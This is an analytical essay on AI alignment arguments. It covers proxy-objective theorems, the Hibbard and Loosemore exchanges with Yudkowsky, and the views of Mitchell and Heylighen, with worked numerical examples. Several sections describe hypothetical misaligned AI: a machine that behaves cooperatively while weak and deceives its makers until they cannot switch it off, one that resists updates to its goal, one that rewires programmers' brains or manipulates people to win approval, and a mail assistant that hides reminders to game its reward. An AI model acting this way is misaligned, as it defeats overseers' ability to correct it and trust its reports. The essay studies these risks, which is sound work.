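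These considerations support concern but don't establish how likely the outcome is, and some are dated. Companies now have strong commercial reasons to sell assistants that respect customers' unstated limits, even if respecting those limits is not useful to the machine. They also train models on human judgements of the models' answers, which provides some of the feedback that Bensinger thought was missing. However, human judges can be wrong or deceived, and rewarding a model for considerate behaviour doesn't necessarily make it care about what people want.

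His version also assumes that programmers write the goal by hand and that the seed then rewrites itself into a superintelligence. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* objects to the first assumption. Developers have found it hard to program explicit values into an AI, and the best chess programs learn by playing many games, not from hand-written rules. Bostrom's suggestion that a strong enough standing desire could override whatever a machine came to believe is less persuasive if nobody can install such a desire directly.

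Training also changes Bensinger's point about timing. In his story, the programmers set the goal before any system can interpret human meaning competently. Today's developers have models that interpret ordinary requests well, and they can use one model to judge the next one's answers during training. This makes "do what I mean" a more practical design than it was in 2013. However, a model can still learn to recognise what people mean without acquiring a lasting motive to act on it.

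### The argument restated for trained systems

Yudkowsky and Soares base their 2025 version on training. They say that modern AIs are grown rather than crafted, meaning that developers adjust an enormous number of parameters until the system behaves well, but cannot specify or read its preferences. The problem in this version is that good behaviour in training is compatible with many different preferences, most of which would have bad results if the AI became powerful enough to act on them fully. This replaces the earlier problem of a programmer defining happiness badly.

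This view does not require an AI to have a single narrow goal. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* allows that an AI might have several human-like drives, such as something like curiosity and something like a wish to conserve nature. Such an AI might then keep a version of humanity that it had edited to suit itself. The piece compares this to conservationists who might remove child-killing mosquitoes from the wild if they could. The piece argues that humans will flourish only if flourishing humans are part of the outcome the AI judges best among those it can reach.

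Even a preference for "free people getting what they want" could go wrong. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or hold everyone to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count nearly all life forms equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. In each, the AI respects some of what people care about but leaves out something anyone would have taken for granted. The examples show how much a short phrase leaves open, but they can't show that the right outcome is unlikely, because training does not produce a random interpretation. The human writing that contains the phrase also contains a great deal of evidence about what people mean by it.

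Yudkowsky and Soares accept that "do what we mean" could work in principle. Developers wouldn't have to list every human preference, because the AI's goal would only have to refer to humanity and what people are trying to do. But they call it a "pipe dream" for AIs produced by current methods, especially if companies are racing each other. They think it is more important for an AI to let people correct it, and they expect this willingness to be hard to preserve as the AI becomes more capable.

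Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI would come to care about people just from encountering the idea in its training text. Humans pick up preferences from their surroundings, but they suspect this is a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure. Even if a young AI had a similar tendency, they mostly wouldn't expect it to survive once the AI began to reflect and modify itself. One reason is goal integrity, since an AI with a settled goal would want to get rid of a habit that let the goal drift. But an AI with conflicting preferences has no settled goal to protect, so developers may have longer to change it than the 2013 argument implies.

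*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* questions whether developers have to hit such a small target. It argues that an AI's motives need not resemble human ones, as long as they lead to safe behaviour whenever the AI actually gets an opportunity to go rogue. A firm refusal to deceive people or seize power might be enough, even in an AI with a poor grasp of human flourishing. The paper concedes that an AI with long-term aims might look for a harmful plan that its refusals did not cover, and that this approach offers no extra protection against an AI that fakes good behaviour during training. Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with an AI that can already reshape the world as it likes, where small errors in what it cares about would be disastrous. If developers can keep AIs from reaching that position, reliable refusals could matter more than whether the AI cares about people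 in exactly the right way.

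## What maximisation does to whatever the objective leaves out

A machine that gives no weight to something people value might still leave it alone, just as people leave most pebbles where they are. Defenders of the warning therefore need a further argument to show that indifference would lead to damage. The usual one concerns what happens to a quantity when a powerful system maximises something else.

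Russell (2014) writes in *Of myths and moonshine* that if an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people may care about one of those variables. The extreme values are a side effect of the system making any change that improves a variable in its objective, however slightly, even if the change makes a variable outside the objective much worse. Suppose a mail assistant's objective is to empty the inbox as fast as possible. Checking whether a file has a backup takes a tenth of a second, so the assistant never checks, although the owner would happily have waited an hour.

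Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, uses the same reasoning against the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks holds that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell replies, much as Bensinger does, that the machine could understand the problems and not care. He calls this indifference inevitable, because if the best plan for reaching the machine's goals causes problems for people, those goals must have omitted something people value. His conclusion holds only if the machine acts solely on the goals people gave it.

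Human agents usually consider more than their stated objective. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a flawed objective to a contract, which can never cover every situation. According to the paper, people fill the gaps by counting it against an action if their community would think it wrong. For example, a builder will not burn the neighbour's fence for warmth just because the contract does not mention it. The mathematical argument is about an agent with no such concerns.

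### Sharing 300 units

Suppose people value three things, in amounts $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and the total value to them is

$$U = \sqrt{x_1} + \sqrt{x_2} + \sqrt{x_3}$$

The square roots mean that each extra unit of a thing is worth less than the one before. A system has 300 units of a resource to divide among the three things.

| What the system does | $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
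| Splits the units evenly | (100, 100, 100) | 30.0 |
| Maximises $x_1$ | (300, 0, 0) | 17.3 |
| Maximises $\sqrt{x_1} + \sqrt{x_2}$ | (150, 150, 0) | 24.5 |
| Stops once $x_1$ reaches 120 and splits the rest evenly | (120, 90, 90) | 29.9 |

The even split is the best possible. Adding $x_2$ to the objective recovers more than half of the loss, but $x_3$ still gets nothing.

Most of the damage comes late. When $x_1$ and $x_3$ each have 100 units, people lose less than a thousandth of a point if the system moves one unit from $x_3$ to $x_1$. They lose 0.97 points when it moves the last unit, with $x_1$ already at 299. The two moves are equally good by the system's objective, since each adds one unit to $x_1$. Someone who watched only the early moves would see little reason to intervene.

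### The general result

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a more general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world is a list of *L* attributes, such as the three amounts above, and people's utility *U* rises with every one of them. A constraint $C(s) \le 0$ limits which states *s* are possible. *C* also rises with every attribute, so when the world is at the limit, one attribute can increase only if another decreases. Each attribute *i* has a minimum value $b_i$. People give a robot a proxy, an objective that rises with some of the attributes but ignores at least one. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go, or keeps raising it without limit.

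Their first theorem says that if this process settles on a final state $s^*$, then

$$s^*_k = b_k \quad \text{for every omitted attribute } k$$

The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little and use the room this created to raise an attribute in the proxy. The original state would therefore not be the best one for the proxy, and the robot would not have settled on it.

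Reaching the floor is not always a disaster. In the example above, if people began with only 20 units of each thing, the value would be 13.4, and a machine that took them to (300, 0, 0) would raise it to 17.3.

The main theorem concerns unlimited losses. It assumes that for every level of utility *u*, the set

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s) \ge u\}$$

is compact. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The theorem says that this condition holds if and only if, for any incomplete proxy and any level *u*, optimisation drives utility to *u* or lower whenever the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. In plain words, if there is no limit to how bad things can get in some respect that the objective ignores, there is no limit to how badly off a full optimiser will leave people.

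The square-root example does not show this, because people who lose all of something lose at most the value it had for them. That may be right for a luxury but not for drinking water. If natural logarithms replace the square roots, an even split is worth 13.8. The total falls to 5.7 if $x_2$ and $x_3$ are left with one unit each, and to −8.1 if they are left with a thousandth of a unit each. As the two amounts approach zero, the total falls without limit, even though $x_1$ is still growing.

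Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but well-being is extremely hard to measure. They include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. In the simulation, the total value to the designers rises, levels off and then falls, and the same happens when the objective contains any other pair of attributes. The system is invented, so the result is not evidence of what real recommenders have done.

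### When an omission is harmless

The theorem assumes that everything people value competes for the same resources, which is often false. Suppose $x_3$ has its own supply of 100 units, which nothing can convert into $x_1$ or $x_2$. A system that maximises $\sqrt{x_1} + \sqrt{x_2}$ will divide the other 200 units evenly, and people will get the full 30 although the objective omits $x_3$. A chess program's objective leaves out nearly everything people care about, but the program can only move pieces on a board.

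Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a similar result for a robot that keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level. If its proxy values the remaining attributes as people do, every gain in the proxy is also a gain for people. They warn that it is hard to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of things. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) hopes that machines uncertain about what people want will show similar caution.

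Defenders of the warning doubt that the resources a machine uses would stay separate from those people need if it became powerful enough. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) considers an AI whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, which it would best achieve by turning all available resources into computers and removing anyone who might interfere. MIRI quotes Yudkowsky's line that "you are made of atoms it can use for something else." Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives a gentler example in which one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but they would be rivals if their projects together needed more energy than there is.

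The harm from an omission therefore depends on the optimiser's power. If the system that maximises $x_1$ can take only 20 units from each of the other variables, the result is (140, 80, 80), which is worth 29.7. This is why a flawed objective can work well for years in a weak system and become dangerous in a strong one. The argument applies only to a machine powerful enough to convert what people need into what it is maximising, and the theorem does not show that anyone will build one.

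The harm also depends on the objective staying fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep gaining if they regularly update the proxy to cover what matters most at the time. This requires a robot that doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can react. The robot must also allow the updates, which a machine with a strong reason to protect its present goal might not do.

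### Stopping at "enough"

The last row of the table suggests that giving the system a target it can reach is an easy remedy. Once $x_1$ reaches 120, the system gains nothing from more of it, so it has no reason to take anything else. People lose less than a tenth of a point.

That figure depends on what happens to the other 180 units. If the system starts from an even split and takes ten units from each of the other two, people get 29.9. But (120, 180, 0) would meet the target equally well, and people would get only 24.4. A modest target removes the reason to take more, but it does not make the system careful about where it takes the units from.

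A system that *maximises* its chance of hitting a modest target may also want a great deal of control. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* describes an AI whose job is to keep the production of widgets at a set level. Let *w* be the number produced and *T* the target, and suppose the AI loses the square of any difference between them. Its expected score is

$$E[-(w-T)^2] = -(E[w]-T)^2 - \mathrm{Var}(w)$$

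Doing the job in the ordinary way can bring the first term to zero. The second term, the variance, measures how much production fluctuates because of strikes, storms and late deliveries. The AI can always improve its score by reducing these fluctuations, so it has a reason to build spare capacity, take over its suppliers and remove people who might get in its way.

This objection is sound, but it applies to a system that still searches for the highest score. A person who needs 120 widgets orders them from a reliable factory and does not look for a plan with a slightly smaller chance of failure, because the first one was good enough. A machine could also take the first plan that passes some threshold. It might still choose a harmful plan, but it would not be under constant pressure to find more extreme ones. So a reachable target is not enough, because how the system chooses its plans also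 matters.

### Wrong weights and small errors

An objective can include everything people value and still do harm by weighting those things wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) studies the states in which nothing can improve without something else getting worse. It proves that if people would find even one of these states catastrophic, some objective that rises with everything they care about will lead there. In the square-root example, a system that gives $x_1$ a hundred times the weight of each of the others leaves the others with 0.03 units each, and people get 17.7.

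But that is an enormous error. If the system gives $x_1$ only twice the proper weight, it chooses (200, 50, 50), which is worth 28.3. The theorem shows that a catastrophic objective exists, not that every slightly wrong one is.

Grace thinks the case for AI risk often overlooks this difference. Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile because leaving out a single component, such as boredom, could produce a future that repeats one perfect moment forever. Grace replies that this example sets a component to zero, so it is weak evidence about smaller errors. A face without a nose also looks wrong, but AI systems that learn to generate faces almost never leave out the nose. She says a child drawing from memory might make that mistake, and suspects that people make similar ones when they try to write down human values. Her comparison is reassuring about what AI can learn, but a system might learn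 human values accurately without adopting them as its goal.

### Having a goal without maximising

All of these results apply to systems that maximise a fixed objective, and an AI trained on an objective may not do so. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that under realistic conditions trained models always deviate systematically from their objective, even if its designers specified it perfectly. This makes the theorem less directly applicable to trained AIs, but the deviations may themselves be harmful.

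Developers see the rise and fall from the recommender example when they train language models. They often use a reward model, which predicts how human judges would score an answer, as a stand-in for what users want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes over-optimisation, where raising this score makes the true objective "get better, then get worse." But the training process does the optimising here, and the finished model may have picked up bad habits from it without trying to maximise anything itself.

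Grace argues more generally that an agent can have a goal without maximising. Finding the option with the highest expected utility is computationally intractable, so every real agent, including every human, falls short of maximising utility. Grace calls such agents pseudo-agents and places them on a rough spectrum. An ordinary thermostat is near one end. A better one might also open and close the windows. A system near the other end keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the owner's culture and building a mining empire.

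She suggests that many useful systems could be far from that end. One could consist of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North", that together reliably make a house tidier. No part of it would search for strange new ways to do so. Similarly, an AI might help make Walmart profitable by planning and forecasting as a good manager would, without ever considering whether to manipulate everybody's brains with nanotechnology.

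One reply is that businesses will want systems closer to the maximising end, because those find opportunities that more reflexive systems miss. Grace accepts that this pressure exists but thinks it is limited. If maximisers tend to cause expensive damage whenever someone specifies their goals slightly wrong, customers have a reason to buy systems that maximise less. She notes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. This would not protect outsiders, since a customer may not mind damage that falls on other people.

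Another reply is that an inconsistent system might notice its inconsistencies and correct them, becoming more like a maximiser over time. Grace agrees there may be some pressure in this direction but doubts it always succeeds. She imagines a system that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers both to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It tries to fix this by valuing oranges and pears equally, but it still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples. She says she does not know how common such failed repairs would be.

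In August 2022, Grace guessed that the systems of the time were more like her bundle of reflexes. Agents that carry out long computer tasks on their own are further along her spectrum, but an agent can plan many steps ahead and still stop when the job is done. How far a particular AI continues past that point depends on its design, and developers can test for it.

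## The view that such an AI would contradict itself

Bill Hibbard objected that the smiling-faces scenario contradicts itself, because a machine able to control the galaxy could surely tell a tiny smiley from a human face. He and Yudkowsky argued the point by email in June 2006, before Yudkowsky published his reply about the many rules that fit one set of examples.

### Telling things apart and classifying them

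Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky had assumed a poor version of his idea. By the time anyone could build a superintelligence, he wrote, they could also build a system that recognised human expressions more accurately than people do. Yudkowsky (2006) answered that more computing power would not help, and referred to a story about the US Army. *Magical Categories* later told the story in full, warning that it might not be true. In the story, researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It sorts another 100 photographs perfectly, but does no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers have photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network has learned to recognise the weather. A much larger network could have learned the same thing from the same photographs.

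Hibbard (2006) asked whether Yudkowsky was predicting a failure of intelligence or of friendliness. He argued that an unintelligent machine would be no threat, and that if the machine was intelligent but unfriendly, Yudkowsky needed an example that did not depend on it failing to recognise a face. Hibbard suggested a machine that recognises people's emotions as well as any human and keeps relearning how to do so as people change. It would count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it had no motive to kill unhappy people, and average everyone's happiness, so that it gained nothing by increasing the population. Yudkowsky dismissed these refinements as rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

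He then distinguished between telling two things apart and classifying them. Any computer can tell a picture of a smiley from a picture of a face, because the pixels differ. But the pixels don't determine whether both count as smiles, so a superintelligence could see the difference and still put them in the same category. Hibbard replied that people agree about categories well enough to understand each other. A sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to agree with them too, he said, "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans."

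Hibbard's objection works only if the machine's general intelligence also determines what it gets rewarded for. Otherwise, a machine could, without contradiction, know exactly what people call a smile while its reward depended on a cruder category. Hibbard's original proposal did not meet this condition, because hard-wiring could have left a highly intelligent machine rewarded according to a simple machine's idea of a smile. Hibbard told Yudkowsky that he no longer supported hard-wiring, and his later design, which keeps learning from human agreement, is less open to this problem.

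### The ghost in the machine

Yudkowsky thought many people were making the same mistake as Hibbard. In a 2011 paper that Loosemore quotes at length, he says that even competent programmers slip into imagining an AI as a ghost in the machine that reviews its code as a set of instructions and corrects anything the programmers got wrong. But as he had told Hibbard, "The AI *is* the code." If nothing in the program compares the machine's goal with what its makers intended, nothing else in the machine will. His earlier essay *Ghosts in the Machine* gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. It found better moves than its programmers could have, but each move still resulted from a chain of causes that began with their code.

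*Are there really no ghosts in the machine?* objects that the ghost argument ignores machine learning, in which a system develops in ways that nobody wrote down. That fairly describes how developers now build AI, but the argument still holds. If a trained system corrects its own goals to fit what people meant, its training gave it that tendency, and different training might not have. The argument rules out only the idea that intelligence alone would supply the correction. It leaves open whether developers could deliberately build in a corrector, as Loosemore thinks they would.

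### Loosemore's argument

Richard Loosemore's main target is a machine that tries to maximise human happiness and decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. He calls it the Maverick Nanny. He says he does not need to assume that the machine shares human values, because his complaint is that it is inconsistent by its own lights. The argument of his 2014 paper, which Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, expanded the following year, runs roughly as follows:

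1. A superintelligent machine knows that its own reasoning can go wrong.
2. Its makers tell it that the drip is not what they meant and that the plan must come from a design error. Their protest is strong evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong.
3. If it proceeds anyway, it must be treating its conclusions as beyond doubt. Loosemore calls this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.
4. The doctrine contradicts what the machine knows about itself.
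5. A machine with such a large contradiction at its core would either break down before it became dangerous or notice the problem and redesign itself.

Loosemore supports the first step with five facts that the machine would know. Many of its abstract concepts have blurred edges, so it could not be sure, for example, that something was an "infelicity". New information may overturn what it believes, and its probabilities may be wrong. Changes to its reasoning methods may have unexpected effects. The machine also has to cut its searches short, so a conclusion can depend on where it stopped. All of this is plausible, and defenders of the warning don't need to deny it.

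The doctrine is more contentious, because nobody in the dispute claims to believe it. Loosemore finds it in the literalness of the Golem Genie, which recognises only precise specifications. In the discussion under *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, he also reports that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro readily accepted that the doctrine was implicit in the kinds of AI they were discussing.

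### What the protest is evidence of

The longer version of Loosemore's paper drew many replies on LessWrong in 2015. One reader imagined programmers who tell a machine to maximise benevolence as defined by code called B001. The machine may realise that the programmers would have preferred a different definition, B002. The reader asked why a machine built to maximise B001 would respond by rewriting itself to maximise B002.

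*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* makes the same reply at greater length. It agrees that the doctrine is "completely crazy" but says that Yudkowsky does not hold it. It argues that the nanny, like Bensinger's genie, would understand the protest but not care.

A calculation shows why the protest need not change the plan. Suppose the machine is initially 90% sure that its makers would want the drip. It thinks there is a 2% chance that they would protest if they did want it, and a 95% chance if they did not. After they protest, the probability that they want it is

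$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.16$$

The machine has corrected its belief about its makers. But the protest doesn't change the machine's estimate of whether the drip would produce the most B001, because people would object to a forced drip just as strongly either way. A machine that cares only about B001 can therefore take the protest fully into account and carry on.

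Another commenter suggested that Loosemore was really describing goal infallibility. A machine can accept that any of its factual or logical beliefs could be wrong without thinking the same of its goal. If its goal is to make people's brain chemistry match a state found in its training data, arguments about true happiness or human rights are irrelevant. If its goal is to do whatever its programmers say will make people happy, they could persuade it that it had misunderstood them, but nobody could persuade it to listen to all of humanity instead.

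The infallibility argument works against a machine whose goal depends on a belief about what its makers want, because such a machine would be ignoring evidence about its own goal if it kept going after a clear protest. The argument fails against a machine that maximises a fixed quantity, because the protest is not evidence that the machine has measured or predicted that quantity wrongly.

Loosemore's point about blurred concepts gives him a better case in intermediate situations. A machine whose goal uses a vague concept of happiness might be unsure whether drugged people qualify. The protest counts heavily if the machine is designed to settle doubtful cases by asking people, but it may hardly count if the machine goes by how closely the drugged people resemble the happy people in its training data.

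The last step, in which the machine redesigns itself, has a similar weakness. Loosemore expects the machine to recommend a safer design because it would predict that its current design was unstable. One of his readers pointed out that the machine would judge any redesign by the goal it already had, so it might repair its reasoning and leave the goal alone, as Bostrom predicts in his goal-integrity argument.

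Another participant in the discussion suggested that a machine with a drive to seek the truth might come to care about real benevolence. But the machine could satisfy that drive by learning what people meant by "benevolence", without becoming benevolent.

### Loosemore's answer

Loosemore told his critics that they were repeating the position he had shown to be incoherent. He said he had introduced the doctrine as a convenient label for something that Yudkowsky and others openly predicted. In their prediction, as he described it, the machine chooses a plan to satisfy a goal statement, sees massive evidence that the plan conflicts with that statement, and follows the literal wording anyway.

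A commenter noticed that the description in the discussion did not quite match the paper's. In the paper, a machine that follows the doctrine is "incapable of considering the hypothesis" that its reasoning has led it astray, whereas in the discussion it realises that it is doing something stupid but cannot help it. Loosemore replied that he saw no substantial difference and had meant something close to the second description.

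The difference is large enough to undermine his argument. A machine has inconsistent beliefs if it knows it can make mistakes but also believes it cannot have made one. It does not contradict itself by pursuing a goal it knows its makers regard as a mistake, just as a chess program would not contradict itself by beating a child it could predict would cry after losing.

Loosemore also describes the goal as an instruction that the machine can read literally or sensibly, rather than as a quantity built into its decision procedure. Yet he said during the discussion that he didn't think goals expressed in language would work.

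Loosemore also questioned the special status of final goals. His critics accepted that a machine would revise an *instrumental* goal if the evidence showed that it was failing. He suggested making friendliness an instrumental goal, under a long, "vague and generous" final goal that included an instruction not to go to extremes. But the developers would still have to turn that vague goal into something the machine could act on, and they could make the same kind of mistake there. He preferred to give final goals no special status and rely on many contextual constraints to control the machine. That machine would be different from the nanny, so its merits would not show that the nanny contradicts itself.

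### Checking with people first

Loosemore's proposal for "checking code" is more useful. This code would compare the machine's plans with its makers' stated intentions and stop the machine if the two did not match. Yudkowsky had called something similar "an extremely good idea", but he warned that a machine built to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that had to consult people before acting would rewire their brains *before* consulting them. He accused Yudkowsky of quietly ranking efficiency above every other consideration, including the check. He thought a trivial change in the machine's priorities would solve the problem.

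The two men were describing different mechanisms. In Yudkowsky's example, approval is part of the machine's score. Suppose an honest request has a 40% chance of winning the programmers' approval and rewiring their brains has a 99% chance. The machine will rewire their brains, even if nobody told it to value efficiency, because that is more likely to win approval.

In Loosemore's design, approval works as a gate. The machine chooses the plan

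$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} E[U \mid a]$$

where *A* contains only plans that people have already approved. Rewiring the programmers is itself a plan, and they have not approved it, so the machine cannot choose it. Yudkowsky's example is therefore a good objection to rewarding approval but not to requiring it in advance.

Loosemore explained in the discussion how he expected the gate to work. The machine would first check whether a plan gave people a choice or forced something on them. If the plan involved force, the machine would consult a sample of people. At the first hint of an objection it would ask everyone on Earth, and a single objection would veto the plan. If each of eight billion people had a one-in-a-million chance of objecting, a typical plan would meet about 8,000 objections, so the machine could never impose a tax or a quarantine.

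A more serious difficulty is that developers would have to make the machine recognise force and approval correctly. If they can get its definition of happiness wrong, they can get these wrong too. If the machine gradually changed what people wanted through messages they were free to ignore, it might not classify that as force. It could also word its request for approval in a way that made people more likely to agree.

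One reader argued that the machine might think in concepts humans don't share, so it would have to translate its plans before anyone could judge them. A machine that could explain its plans well enough for people to approve only the acceptable ones would already have solved most of the original problem. Loosemore replied that people could refuse a plan that even experts did not understand. That would protect them from plans they knew they didn't understand, but not from a plan that seemed clear and left out the part they would have objected to.

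None of this shows that a nanny *without* checking code would contradict itself. But Loosemore has a good reply to anyone who thinks disaster is inevitable. He points out that the scenarios are supposed to go wrong even when the makers have done their best, and competent makers would probably include some check.

### How the machine could have grown up

Loosemore also argues that a machine that ignores overwhelming evidence about the drip is unlikely to have done so only once. He thinks it more likely that "it spent its entire childhood pulling the same kind of stunt", in which case it could never have become superintelligent. He agreed in the discussion that certain planning mechanisms would produce the behaviour he was criticising, but he expected them to produce so much other incoherent behaviour that the machine would never learn enough to outsmart humanity.

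This argument is somewhat persuasive, and it does not require the machine to have contradictory beliefs. Developers are unlikely to end up with a superintelligence that regularly misjudges evidence, because those errors would undermine its work on almost every task. *Complexity of value* adds that a system trained to find correct answers to many different problems should develop a core ability to find the truth, which would help it with new problems. A machine with that ability would be unlikely to believe that most people *wanted* a dopamine drip.

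But the nanny in the warning can learn from evidence. While it is weak, it has good reason to respond to its makers' protests, because they could switch it off. It might drop a plan as soon as they complained, learn quickly from the experience, and seem cooperative. Loosemore assumes that a nanny that ignores the final protest must have ignored earlier ones too, but it could start ignoring protests only when its makers could no longer stop it.

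Yudkowsky had told Hibbard something similar in 2006. He argued that a young AI cannot tile the galaxy with smileys, so its developers get no chance to teach it that smileys do not count as smiles. This probably underestimates what developers could learn from a weak AI. A young smile maximiser with a robot arm could tape photographs of smiling people in front of its camera. Its developers would see this and could train it to stop.

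How much this helped would depend on what the machine learned. It might learn that pictures of smiles never count, or only that it should not tape photographs to its camera. *Complexity of value* argues that good conduct lacks the simple core that truth-finding probably has, so a system trained to behave well in several situations may still behave badly in a very different one.

Tests have a similar limit. If a failure appears in a fraction *p* of test situations, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is

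$$(1-p)^n$$

If a failure appears once in a thousand situations, 10,000 tests would have less than a one-in-20,000 chance of missing it. But a failure that requires nanotechnology the machine does not yet have cannot appear in the tests, however many the developers run.

Training can also preserve a visible fault if the people judging the machine do not recognise it as one. Suppose a company rewards a mail assistant when customers report fewer missed messages. The assistant might learn to delete the reminders that would have told customers what they had missed. Customers would then report fewer missed messages, and the company would reward the assistant for making the problem harder to see.

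A machine that is far-sighted enough might deliberately hide a fault. A commenter on *Magical Categories* considered a machine that values every smile equally and expects to mass-produce them later. The few smiles it could get by pleasing its programmers would be worth almost nothing in comparison, so its main reason to behave well would be to trick them into letting it continue. A machine that cared only about the next hour would have no such reason. When its makers corrected its visible behaviour, the far-sighted machine could also learn what they could detect.

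## The view that general intelligence brings common sense and values with it

Loosemore argued that a machine able to ignore everyone's protests would have failed to learn long before it became dangerous. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a broader argument about how intelligence develops. She thinks a machine could not become generally intelligent without common sense, values and social judgement. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), dismisses the same scenarios for nearly the opposite reason, since he holds that goals are separate from intelligence.

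### Goals that grow with the mind

In her 2019 reply to Russell, Mitchell describes human intelligence as a strongly integrated system. She says its emotions, desires and sense of self can't easily be separated from the rest, and she expects the same of a generally intelligent machine. On her account, the machine's objectives would develop along with its other abilities as it became part of human society. Nobody would insert an objective, so Russell's worry about people inserting the wrong one would not apply. The machine's common sense and values would also restrain how it pursued its objectives. Mitchell suspects, though she writes "I can't prove it", that emotions and irrational biases help make people general thinkers rather than "narrow savants".

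Mitchell cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and answered "perhaps not". Human neurons do complex calculations, but people can't feed a grocery bill into them directly. Mitchell infers that a thinking machine might also be unable to use the speed of its own circuits. This is a fair warning against assuming that a general AI would keep every advantage of a calculator. But a shopper can add fast with a pocket calculator without any access to her neurons, and an AI can write and run a short program.

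Mitchell and Russell later argued the point on the Munk Debates podcast. According to the blog post *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, Mitchell said that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe for some simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so nobody should call its intelligence superhuman. Russell answered that a powerful system could have harmful goals as easily as beneficial ones, and that it is very hard to write down what people mean by "good" in a single objective. The post concludes that they meant different things by "intelligent". The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon base an argument on this ambiguity.

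A reader of the post made the more useful point that a capable AI could probably tell what people say from what they mean, but that Mitchell seems to assume it would also examine its own trained motives and correct them to match what people meant. People often don't do this. A woman may discover that her parents wanted her to have a different desire, and still keep her own.

Mitchell's account is also less reassuring than it seems. If a machine's goals grow out of its upbringing, its developers cannot simply choose them, and she says they would not be easy to align. Human societies have raised many intelligent people who saw nothing wrong with slavery. Yudkowsky and Soares also believe AIs are grown, which is one reason they expect the goals to turn out badly.

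### Values as a guide to what matters

Mitchell does not explain in detail why general intelligence should need values, but Heylighen (2026) offers an explanation in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He accepts that treating intelligence and values as independent is "convenient for mathematical modeling", but calls it highly unrealistic for living minds. He argues that knowledge and values evolved together because both helped organisms survive. When a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry, the taste is both a judgement that the berry is bad and a prediction that it would make the animal ill. Similarly, vision picks out dangers and opportunities and largely filters out the background.

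Heylighen thinks that intelligence depends on this selectiveness, because of the frame problem. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and he takes a game to last about 60 turns. The number of possible sequences is therefore about

$$30^{60} \approx 4 \times 10^{88}$$

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Nobody can check them all, and life offers many more options than chess. A reasoner needs something to tell it what deserves attention, and Heylighen says that values do this. He argues that a machine with a single overriding goal would have to search without their help. It might try to list everything that could obstruct paperclip production, including hurricanes, termites, nesting birds and concrete rot. It would then have to consider how its solutions interact, since replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but brings rust.

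The argument gives a good reason to think that a capable agent needs a filter for what is relevant, but the filter need not contain human values. Strong chess programs avoid checking $10^{88}$ sequences. They can learn which positions tend to lead to a win, and their filter contains nothing else. A paperclip maximiser could likewise learn which situations tend to lead to more paperclips. It wouldn't need a complete list of obstacles, just as people have built cities without one. This filter might still fail outside a factory, because the world is much more varied than a chessboard and doesn't allow millions of practice games.

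Heylighen's argument also leaves open which values an intelligent mind would have. He says natural selection promotes selfishness, and that at the most basic level an organism cares only about its own survival and that of its offspring. An intelligence that evolved together with its values could therefore be ruthless. He doesn't expect this of AI, because AI did not evolve by competing to survive. He thinks AI has no inherent values, and that language models acquire human values from their training text. If so, their good values come from a particular method of training, and a general intelligence built in another way might not share them.

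### What human minds show

Clinical evidence supports part of what Mitchell and Heylighen say. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, whose frontal lobes had been damaged by a brain tumour and the operation to remove it. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests and could reason sensibly about social situations, but he felt little emotion and could no longer manage his life. He might spend a whole afternoon at work deciding whether to sort papers by date or by size, and he lost his savings in a business venture that others had warned him against. Elliot had plenty of knowledge but could not decide what mattered, much as Heylighen would predict.

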